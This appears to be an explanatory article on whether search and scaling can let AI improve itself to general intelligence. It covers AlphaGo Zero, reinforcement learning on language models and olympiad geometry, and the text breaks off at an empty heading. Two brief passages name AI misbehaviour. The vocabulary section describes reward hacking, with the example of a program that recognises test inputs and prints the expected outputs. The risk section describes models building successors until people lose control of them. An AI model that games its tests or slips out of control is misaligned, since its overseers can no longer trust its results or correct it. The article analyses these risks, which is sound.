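# Can search and scaling lead AI to improve itself up to general intelligence?

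## What is being claimed, and what would have to be true?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement to an AI system makes the system better at producing the next one. The idea dates from the late 1950s and remained a thought experiment until the 2020s, when AI companies began to hand parts of their own research to the models they were building. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that no AI system could yet design and develop its own successor without people. It added that such a system was not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

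Supporters of one version of the idea say that enough computing power, used to train models and search for solutions, will produce AI that improves itself up to general intelligence with few new ideas from people. Sceptics expect the process to stall. Some doubt that a machine can tell a good research result from a bad one without a person's help. Others think that computing power will run short, or that search will not find the missing concepts.

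### The vocabulary

In AI, search means generating many candidate answers, moves or programs and keeping those that pass a test. A chess program searches when it tries out sequences of moves and keeps the one that leads to the best position. The verifier is whatever applies the test. For a computer program, it may be a suite of tests. For a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. For an essay or a research plan, the verifier is usually a person, or a model trained to imitate a person's judgement. Verifiers differ in the resources they use and in how easily a bad candidate slips past them. For example, a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs will pass its tests but be useless for anything else. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on a test without doing what the test was meant to measure.

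Brute-force search tries candidates with little or no guidance about which are promising, and the number of candidates can quickly become too large to try. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means about 35⁸ lines of play, or 2.3 trillion. Each additional move multiplies that by 35. In guided search, a trained model proposes or ranks the candidates. If the model can narrow each position to three moves, the same lookahead takes 3⁸ lines, or 6,561, but the search never considers a winning move that the model left out.

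Compute is the computing power used to train a model, run it or test ideas. Scaling means raising performance by using more compute, more data or a larger model with much the same method. An example is training a larger language model, which learns to predict the next piece of a text, on ten times as much text. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give rough estimates of recent growth in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year and investment in hardware about 2.5 times, so the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Better algorithms, which reach the same performance with less compute, contribute another factor of about three. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year.

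Cheaper chips and bigger budgets are scaling in the strict sense. Better algorithms, however, have to be discovered, and self-improving AI would do much of its work there. Genewein and colleagues attribute the algorithmic gains mostly to many small changes that build on one another, with few breakthroughs on the order of the transformer (the network design behind today's language models). This is some reason to think that an AI that searches persistently could find more of these small changes.

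Search and training also build on each other. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, describes a neural network that learned from the values a chess engine's search had assigned to moves, and then played strongly without searching. In a search-and-train loop, the trained network guides a new search and is then trained again on what that search finds. Much of the training in such loops is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

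Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. DeepMind's AlphaGo does not qualify, because it played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as reaching the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, while Sunehag defines it as the ability to do all economically valuable cognitive work. The difference matters for self-improvement because the median person cannot do AI research, so a system could meet the first definition and still be unable to help build its successor. However, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, as current models already are.

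### From the "ultraintelligent machine" to the Bitter Lesson

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the core argument twice. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he imagined a machine good enough to design a better machine, and foresaw an "explosion" after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. In the better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. The argument assumes that the first ultraintelligent machine exists,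 and leaves open how anyone would get one and whether each round of design becomes harder than the last.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the term "seed AI" in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He contrasted this with human culture, which grows faster and faster because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, while the brains acquiring it stay roughly the same. Yudkowsky called culture's growth weak self-improvement. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also raise the intelligence of whatever is making them.

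Yudkowsky was sceptical of the shortcut that the strong claim about compute relies on. He argued that a seed AI needs some general intelligence before self-improvement becomes effective, and that there would be no "exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". At an early stage, when the system's way of improving itself is about as sophisticated as a classical search tree, he expected exponentially more compute to produce only linear gains, and only certain kinds of improvement however much was used. Another part of the same work has held up badly. Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence needed many specialised subsystems planned by human designers, and distrusted the search for a single general process, but the models that now write code and prove theorems came mostly from applying a fairly uniform training process at enormous scale.

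The best-known account of why things went that way is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, the program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

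Sutton argues that researchers plan as if the available computation were fixed, when it grows enormously over slightly more than the length of a typical project. In his account, built-in knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off and the knowledge gets in the way. He identifies search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

Results since 2019 have mostly supported Sutton, but it is less clear how far his lesson applies to self-improvement. Success in each of the four fields was easy to measure, by whether a game was won, a word correctly transcribed or an image correctly labelled. People also supplied the general method in each field. Modern vision networks, as Sutton notes, keep convolution and certain kinds of invariance, and researchers had to think of those. The lesson is that machines should discover the content of knowledge for themselves, which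 leaves open whether they can also discover the methods.

A 2026 essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argued that search and scaling can lead AI to improve itself up to general intelligence, because hand-made methods always lose to scalable ones in the end and there is no reason to exempt AI research. This may be right, but it extrapolates from fields like chess, where trying out a move takes almost no compute, to AI research, where trying out one idea can require a training run.

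### Improving, and improving at improving

A coding assistant that goes from fixing 40 bugs a week to fixing 60 has improved, but the improvement is recursive only if it also makes the next improvement to the assistant easier. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, can improve itself without this recursion. When it compiles its own code, the result is a faster compiler. Repeating the process brings no further gain, because the faster compiler applies the same rewriting rules.

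In Sunehag's chess example, an engine can play better by searching longer, which Sunehag calls grind. It can also consult a table of solved endgames to play equally well with less work. Sunehag uses "grasp" for doing more with a given amount of work. Neither changes how people improve the engine, but a more efficient program for generating endgame tables does, because it reduces the work needed for the next upgrade. Under Sunehag's criterion for recursive self-improvement, a system must help build a successor for which the next upgrade of similar size takes less work, or for which the same resources produce a bigger upgrade, and these gains must continue through a whole sequence of successors.

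Anthropic defines the term differently, as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. A process could meet one definition and not the other. An AI might build its successor without human help while each generation takes more work than the last, which would satisfy Anthropic's definition but not Sunehag's. A laboratory full of people might use each model to reduce the work needed for the next improvement, which would satisfy Sunehag's definition even though the process is nowhere near fully autonomous.

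*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) tests for self-improvement by whether a change that a system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. The survey describes most existing systems as precursors, because their solutions or designs get better while the outer rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes stay largely fixed. Passing this test is not enough, since a system can rewrite its own improvement procedure and make it worse. Duan and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of recursion, as described in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026). Recursion is structural when an inherited change controls a later round of improvement, and effective only when that change also produces better successors on a comparable budget, under independent assessment.

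### Four links

The claim that search and scaling can carry AI to general intelligence through self-improvement is really a chain of four claims.

1. Skill: search and training reach superhuman performance where answers can be checked.
2. Transfer: that performance carries over to work that is hard to check, including AI research.
3. Use: AI systems apply it to improving AI systems.
4. Compounding: the gains build on each other instead of fading.

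The most familiar way the argument can fail is that skill in one domain doesn't transfer to others. Deep Blue beat the best chess player in the world in 1997, and Yudkowsky used it as an example of a solution that would not generalise outside its domain. Language models are far broader and now solve olympiad mathematics as well, but a proof is right or wrong in a way that a research agenda is not. Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own models shows partial transfer. The models matched or outperformed skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained when they had to choose the goal.

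Transfer would not guarantee large-scale use. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI is not an "armchair science," so even fully automated researchers would have to wait and pay for training runs and experiments. People can also be the constraint. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once its models were producing much more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI systems did 80 percent of the work of building a model instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, the whole job would go only five times faster.

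These steps don't have to happen in strict order, because AI systems can be used in AI research before transfer is complete. Much of AI development can be checked. For example, models are already good at making training code run faster while it still passes the same correctness tests. So AI systems can speed up AI research, perhaps by a lot, while a person still decides what to research. This kind of research automation, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, may or may not compound.

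Compounding is the hardest link to establish. Hall (2007), in *Self-Improving AI*, gave the clearest reason to treat it separately. If people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine could build another at the same level, but it doesn't follow that either the people or the machine could keep improving without limit. Genewein and colleagues add an empirical worry that repeated loops often level off, for which they cite AlphaZero (DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go), or degenerate when a model trains repeatedly on its own output.

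A visible speed-up does not settle the question either. Sunehag shows that progress can accelerate over calendar time even as each comparable improvement takes more total work, because more machines and people are working at once. Even if improvements do compound for a while, they could level off before reaching general intelligence, which is why economists' growth models matter to the argument.

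### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

Oversight can go only as fast as people can read the code, test a new model for dangerous abilities and work out why it misbehaved. If the loop needs people to judge its results, they also have a natural place to intervene. Without them, according to Anthropic, the pace would depend entirely on the supply of compute and how efficiently algorithms use it. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could then compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, was conceivable as soon as 2027. He thought work on alignment and monitoring was unlikely to move fast enough to let developers use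 the full acceleration. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. They caution that a widening gap does not in itself mean catastrophe, since existing safeguards may have margin to spare. They also think that much more limited systems could be hard to control even without self-improvement, if they were deployed widely enough.

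## How can a system teach itself by searching?

A system can teach itself by repeatedly searching for answers and training on the results, if the search finds better answers than the system gives unaided and something reliable tells the better answers from the worse ones. DeepMind showed in 2017 how far this can go in board games. AI companies now use a looser version of this loop on language models, and researchers disagree about whether it improves them in the same way or mostly makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

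### Learning Go from the rules alone

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. That version had learned partly from the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, started with only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single neural network with two outputs. For any board position, it gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network begins with random settings, so at first both outputs are worthless.

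To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play more than others. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree. It favours moves that have scored well so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search updates the average value of every move along the path. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program picks a move based on how often the search visited each one.

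Training pulls the network's two outputs towards better targets. The move probabilities p should match the search's visit frequencies π, and the forecast v should match the actual result of the game z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the quantity that training minimises is

(z − v)² − π · log p

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 percent, but the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The training target for that move is then 75 percent. After enough corrections like this, the network proposes the move straight away, and the next search can use its simulations to look further ahead. The game result matters because the search averages the network's own evaluations, which could all be wrong in the same direction, while the rules of Go determine the winner regardless of what the network predicted.

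DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used nearly the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its training figures, from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), appear below alongside those for AlphaGo Zero.

| Program | Game | Games against itself | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | Go | 4.9 million | about 3 days |
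| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Go | 29 million | about 40 days |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

AlphaZero's training took only hours because it used so much hardware. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games by searching for moves, and only 64, of a newer type, to train the network. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one.

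After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, then a champion chess program. It examined 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

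The ratings of the larger AlphaGo Zero show how much its network had learned and how much search still added. On the Elo scale used to rate Go programs, a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search, while its network alone, playing whichever move it thought most probable, rated 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system, though an extrapolation that large is only rough. Yet even without lookahead, the network was nearly as strong as the original AlphaGo, which rated 3,144 and had beaten the European champion two years earlier, in 2015, using search and 176 graphics processors.

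The idea of learning from search is older than AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues cite Meep, a chess program that started with random evaluation values, adjusted them to match the results of its own searches, and won 13 of 15 games against international masters. In 2017, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber developed much the same loop as AlphaGo Zero, independently, for the board game Hex. In their method, called expert iteration, a neural network (the apprentice) learns to imitate a tree search (the expert), and the improved network then guides the search. People still dispute what AlphaGo Zero showed about general intelligence, but it convincingly demonstrated that the loop can greatly improve a system without human examples.

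### The same loop with a language model

Language models usually use a cruder search. The model writes many complete solutions to a problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. No tree search improves each step. The checker typically compares the final answer with a known one, or runs a program against its tests. A solution with faulty reasoning therefore passes if its final answer is correct, which is one of several ways checks can fail.

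An early version was STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. Their model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and they trained it on the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, then repeated the cycle. When the model failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning without the hint. This lets the model learn from problems it can't yet solve, but only if someone already knows the answers.

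Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It became central to AI development with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls R1 the first model with downloadable weights to match or surpass o1. DeepSeek also showed that reinforcement learning could start directly from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. DeepMind's AlphaProof took an approach closer to AlphaZero's, but with formal proofs instead of games.

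Many laboratories use a training rule called GRPO, which scores each solution against the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a model makes eight attempts at a problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and only one attempt succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the success gets about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the success and mildly away from the failures. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the hardest problems, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues,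 2026) points out.

A system can also improve while its model stays fixed, by using better prompts, notes and tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as usually faster and easier to undo than updating the model, though updating the model spreads the gain across many tasks. The search-and-train loop updates the model.

### Why problems have to come in order

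If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 1 percent chance per try, the model has a 63 percent chance of finding a solution within 100 tries. If training on that solution and others like it raises p to 5 percent, the chance of success within 100 tries rises to 99 percent. In this range, alternating between search and training works very well because the model finds enough solutions to learn from, and each improvement helps it find more.

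If the model solves a problem only once in a billion tries, a hundred tries have a one in ten million chance of success, and even as many tries as a whole training run makes would probably fail. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 training steps in its experiments, with 512 problems per step and 16 solutions per problem, or about 1.6 million solutions in total. If all of them had been attempts at a single one-in-a-billion problem, the chance of even one success would have been about 1 in 600.

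When a problem is too hard for search to solve in a reasonable number of tries, the model can start with easier ones. Suppose that a hard problem needs three ideas, and that the model finds each of them independently once in 1,000 tries. It will find all three together only once in a billion tries. Now give the model practice problems that each need only one of the ideas. In 1,000 tries at one of these, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so training can begin. If practice raises the chance of finding each idea to one in 10, the chance of solving the hard problem rises to one in 1,000. That is a million times higher than before, even though the model has never solved the hard problem or learned from attempting it.

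*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar case from theory and experiment. It argues that a model that gets better at sub-tasks it can already solve can build longer chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. But this works only if the hard problem breaks into pieces that easier problems also use. If the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing an idea that no easier problem uses, practice on easier problems won't improve those odds.

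A program that learns a game by playing itself gets its lessons in the right order without anyone designing a syllabus. Its opponent is always as strong as it is, so at every level each game yields a winner and a loser to learn from. Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it showed the basics of territory and of which groups of stones survive, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several fights going on at once.

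In mathematics or programming, somebody or something has to find the problems and put them in order. *CoScale-RL* (2026) restricts reinforcement learning to problems that the model has begun to solve, and collects more worked solutions for the rest. Cai and colleagues sorted problems by how many tries a model needed, from one to more than 256, and moved the training towards harder groups as the model improved. They also added a stronger model's worked solutions for 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model could solve. On average, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. So a model can be trained past its old limit, but these models had help from a stronger one, and the experiment doesn't show how far they would have got alone.

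### Training data for the next model

In a January 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reposted, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that most people had missed much of the point of a reasoning model like o1, which is to produce training data for the next model rather than to be deployed. When o1 reaches a correct answer after many wrong turns, a developer can remove the wrong turns and train the next model, o3, on what remains. o3 then makes better first guesses, so its own searches get further, and the cycle repeats.

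Gwern expected this to work because search lets a model perform like a much larger one. The cleaned-up solutions are therefore a sample of what a stronger future model would write, and the company can have them now. Search alone would not be enough, because scores rise quickly with extra searching and then level off. The company has to train the model on the solutions so that the next round of search starts with a better model. If Gwern was right, the largest data centres would be used mostly for search, and customers would get small, cheap models trained to imitate the strongest one, which outsiders might never see.

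The resemblance to AlphaGo Zero is deliberate, and Gwern compared OpenAI's progress to AlphaGo's rating curve. But Gwern was interpreting OpenAI's work from outside the company, and did not claim that OpenAI had reached AGI or was about to. Gwern also acknowledged that this kind of training might be a one-time boost to benchmark scores, unless the skills carried over to quite different tasks.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that the central question about inference, the compute a company spends on running a model, is whether companies use it mainly to serve customers or mainly to make training data. The answer matters outside the laboratory. For example, rapid growth in inference for customers would reduce the impact of the first human-level models.

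Gwern's loop can keep improving the system only if training on the solutions lets it solve new problems and each round stays affordable. Research published later in 2025 cast doubt on both conditions.

### New abilities, or more reliable old ones?

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities its base model lacked. They gave each model k tries at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any try succeeded, a measure called pass@k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 is a rough measure of what the model can reach by searching.

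Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and tested it on held-out competition mathematics. Before training, the model solved 10.2 percent of problems when given one try (pass@1) and 69.1 percent when given 256 tries (pass@256). After 450 training steps, pass@1 had risen to 28.3 percent, but pass@256 had fallen to 63.9 percent. On coding problems and problems with images, trained models were also ahead on the first few tries, but their base models had overtaken them by tens or hundreds of tries. On the 30 questions of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model eventually solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

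Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand and found at least one sound solution to most of them. They concluded that the training had not added fundamentally new reasoning, which they attribute to where the search starts. AlphaGo Zero began from random play and could explore in any direction, whereas a language model begins with strong tendencies from its pretraining. These make it feasible to search an enormous space of possible texts, but they also keep the search close to what the model would have written anyway.

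In AlphaGo Zero, the network improved both with and without search. In these experiments, the model got better without search, but the range of problems it could solve with search shrank. A training loop like this would eventually stop improving, because each round depends on learning from the rare successes on hard problems.

But Yue and colleagues tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters, with modest amounts of training, and left open whether a model given much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake its base model. They also tested a single round of training, whereas Gwern described a succession of models. And they found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems it could solve. Gwern's loop is a sort of distillation in which the teacher is the same model with far more compute. Yue and colleagues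 used a different and much better model as the teacher, so their experiment doesn't show whether the same model with a search budget could serve as one.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replied in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the fall in pass@256 reflects how people train more than what training can do. If a model gets one of eight attempts right, its success rate is probably near 1 in 8, and 256 tries are then almost certain to include a success. More practice on that problem can't improve pass@256 and can only narrow the model's range of solutions, yet ordinary training includes a great deal of such practice. In their own run, the share of training spent on problems that the model already solved at least seven times in eight rose from 16 to 64 percent. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only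 from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

Early in this training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. That seems to contradict Cai and colleagues' point that a model learns nothing from such problems, but the scoring probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues' checker gives a wrong answer −1, and unless the training rule subtracts the group's average, a group of failures can still steer the model away from what it has tried.

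By October 2026 the evidence was mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them with up to 1,024 tries per problem. The most common pattern, especially in mathematics, was the one that Yue and colleagues had found. But on a planning task that the Qwen model could rarely solve, training raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the change on one coding benchmark.

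They also compared the strategies that the Qwen model used before and after training. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7 percent of its solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence that training produced new strategies, because 16 attempts can easily miss one that the base model uses once in a hundred. More generally, in Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, shifting probability among strategies that a system already has is enough to make the set of problems it can solve grow or shrink.

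A system can improve itself without finding strictly new strategies. A strategy that the base model would use once in ten million tries is useless in practice, so training that raises the rate to once in a hundred effectively adds an ability. But training can reinforce a success only after one occurs, so it reaches such rare strategies only indirectly, through easier problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities unresolved. It reports a tentative consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens what the base model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

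The most optimistic evidence from a large company is Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which reports that pass@1 and pass@16 both rose steadily on the training problems and that accuracy also rose on problems outside the training set. It also reports that the model became more reliable without losing diversity, but sixteen tries are too few to show that diversity was preserved. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base models often caught up with the trained models only after tens or hundreds of tries.

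### What each round costs

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised the other doubt in October 2025. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses OpenAI's own charts, which plot scores on a mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic scale. Giving a model 100 times more compute for thinking typically raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent. Giving o1 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised its score only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent by training alone would take 10,000 times more compute. In OpenAI's chart for o3, the score rose from about 26 to 88 percent as compute increased 10,000 times, which fits this estimate.

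The early gains were still cheap because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 might have raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. It brought the same benefit as letting the model think three times as long, which a company would otherwise have to pay for at every use. The gains become expensive once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, a point that xAI's Grok 4 seemed to have reached by July 2025. Another tenfold increase then multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and the one after that by nearly ten. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which is not feasible. The research group Epoch AI raised a milder version of this worry in *How far can reasoning models scale*. It expected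 reinforcement learning to catch up with total training compute, perhaps within a year, and then to grow about fourfold a year, the same rate as training compute overall.

Ord's arithmetic is a serious problem for a loop that runs on compute alone. Meta's steady gains don't solve it, because Meta describes them as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. That is the pattern Ord objected to. Performance may also flatten sooner than this trend predicts. Cheng and colleagues fitted a log-linear curve and one that bends towards a ceiling to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued both runs to 350 steps. One run stayed on the log-linear curve. The other, which included the coding problems, fell below it and followed the curve with the ceiling more closely. This is at most a hint of a ceiling, because the extra steps less than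 doubled the compute.

But Ord's estimate assumes a fixed training method. Genewein and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. If that rate applied to reinforcement learning, it would be worth a tenfold increase in compute roughly every two years. The wasteful training that Chen and colleagues describe suggests there is room for improvement. The comparison with thinking time also matters less to a company that uses its models to train their successors, since it pays for training once and benefits in every later search. Frontier models have kept improving quickly since Ord wrote, but companies rarely publish how much they spend on reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how much of that progress came from more compute and how much from better methods.

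The mechanism Gwern described is real, and it works best where problems are plentiful, checkable and graded in difficulty. It is still unclear whether it can keep improving a model generation after generation, as it did in Go. The public experiments train small models for only one or a few rounds, and nobody outside the AI companies has been able to measure whether successive frontier models can solve a growing range of problems by searching.

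## How did machines come to solve olympiad mathematics, and how much was brute force?

AI systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and all six in 2026. Something close to brute force has rivalled the best students only in geometry. In algebra, number theory and combinatorics, every system that reached medal level used a trained model to decide what to try, and extra searching helped only up to a point.

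The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students and dates from 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, all under 20, who sit two sessions of four and a half hours with three problems in each. Every problem requires a written proof and carries seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The problems are new every year, so a system can't simply recall the solutions. But contestants know that every problem has a solution, and that they can find it using a fixed body of fairly elementary mathematics.

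### Geometry without any learning

A deduction engine starts from the facts in a geometry problem and applies a fixed list of "if X, then Y" rules to every combination of points it can. It adds each new fact to the known ones and repeats until the rules produce nothing new. This is brute force, but the search space is small enough that it usually finishes in seconds. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) translated 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards into a language that such programs can read. The engine solved 7 of them with deduction rules alone. When it also wrote known angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and solved those, the total rose to 14.

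The engine gets stuck when a proof needs a point that isn't in the problem. Suppose triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. One proof adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match too. In a harder problem there may be hundreds of places to add a point, and the proof may need several new points. With 500 options each time, there are 125 million ways to add three points.

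The mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published a method in 1978 that needs no extra points. It gives every point coordinates and turns each condition into a polynomial equation. "AB is perpendicular to CD", for example, becomes

(x_B − x_A)(x_D − x_C) + (y_B − y_A)(y_D − y_C) = 0

A mechanical calculation then decides whether the conclusion follows from the conditions. In theory the method can settle all 30 problems, but the polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of memory, and the output is not a proof that a person can easily follow. Trinh and colleagues gave the method 48 hours per problem and counted 10 solved.

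That figure was too low. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) ran Wu's method with different software and solved 15 of the 30 problems, even though they could not translate four of them for the software. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each on a laptop. Wu's method and the deduction engine, run side by side with a limit of five minutes per problem, solved 21. An estimate based on contest scores suggests that the average IMO contestant would have solved 15.2, the average silver medallist 22.9 and the average gold medallist 25.9. So two old methods, with no training and very little computing power, came close to the average silver medallist on these problems.

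### Learning where to add a point

AlphaGeometry, the DeepMind system that Trinh and colleagues presented, pairs the deduction engine with a language model that only suggests new points. The model's training used no human proofs. A program drew nearly a billion random diagrams, ran the engine on each, and traced every fact the engine found back to the conditions it depended on. Some proofs used a point that the theorem's statement didn't need to mention. A solver who saw only the statement would have to invent that point, so the program recorded adding it as a step in the proof. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included such a step.

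To solve a new problem, AlphaGeometry first runs the engine. If that fails, the language model suggests a point, the engine deduces everything that follows, and the two take turns until they reach the goal or run out of time. The search keeps up to 512 of the most promising attempts at once. Trinh and colleagues reported that the system solved 25 problems. The same engine with human-written rules for adding points solved 18, given 250 parallel workers and an hour and a half. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 when it kept only eight attempts at once, which is good evidence that training had replaced a lot of search.

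AlphaGeometry 2 had a faster engine, a richer language for stating problems, and models based on Google's Gemini and trained on about 300 million theorems. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, tested it on all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, split into 50. It solved 42, compared with 27 for its predecessor. The engine solved 16 alone, and the other 26 needed the language model to suggest extra points for the diagram. Using only the model's most likely suggestion at each step, with no search, the system solved 2 of those 26. Sampling 32 suggestions raised that to 9, and the full search solved them all. AlphaGeometry 2 therefore still depended heavily on search, though its model was much better than random at guiding it.

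### Adding points at random

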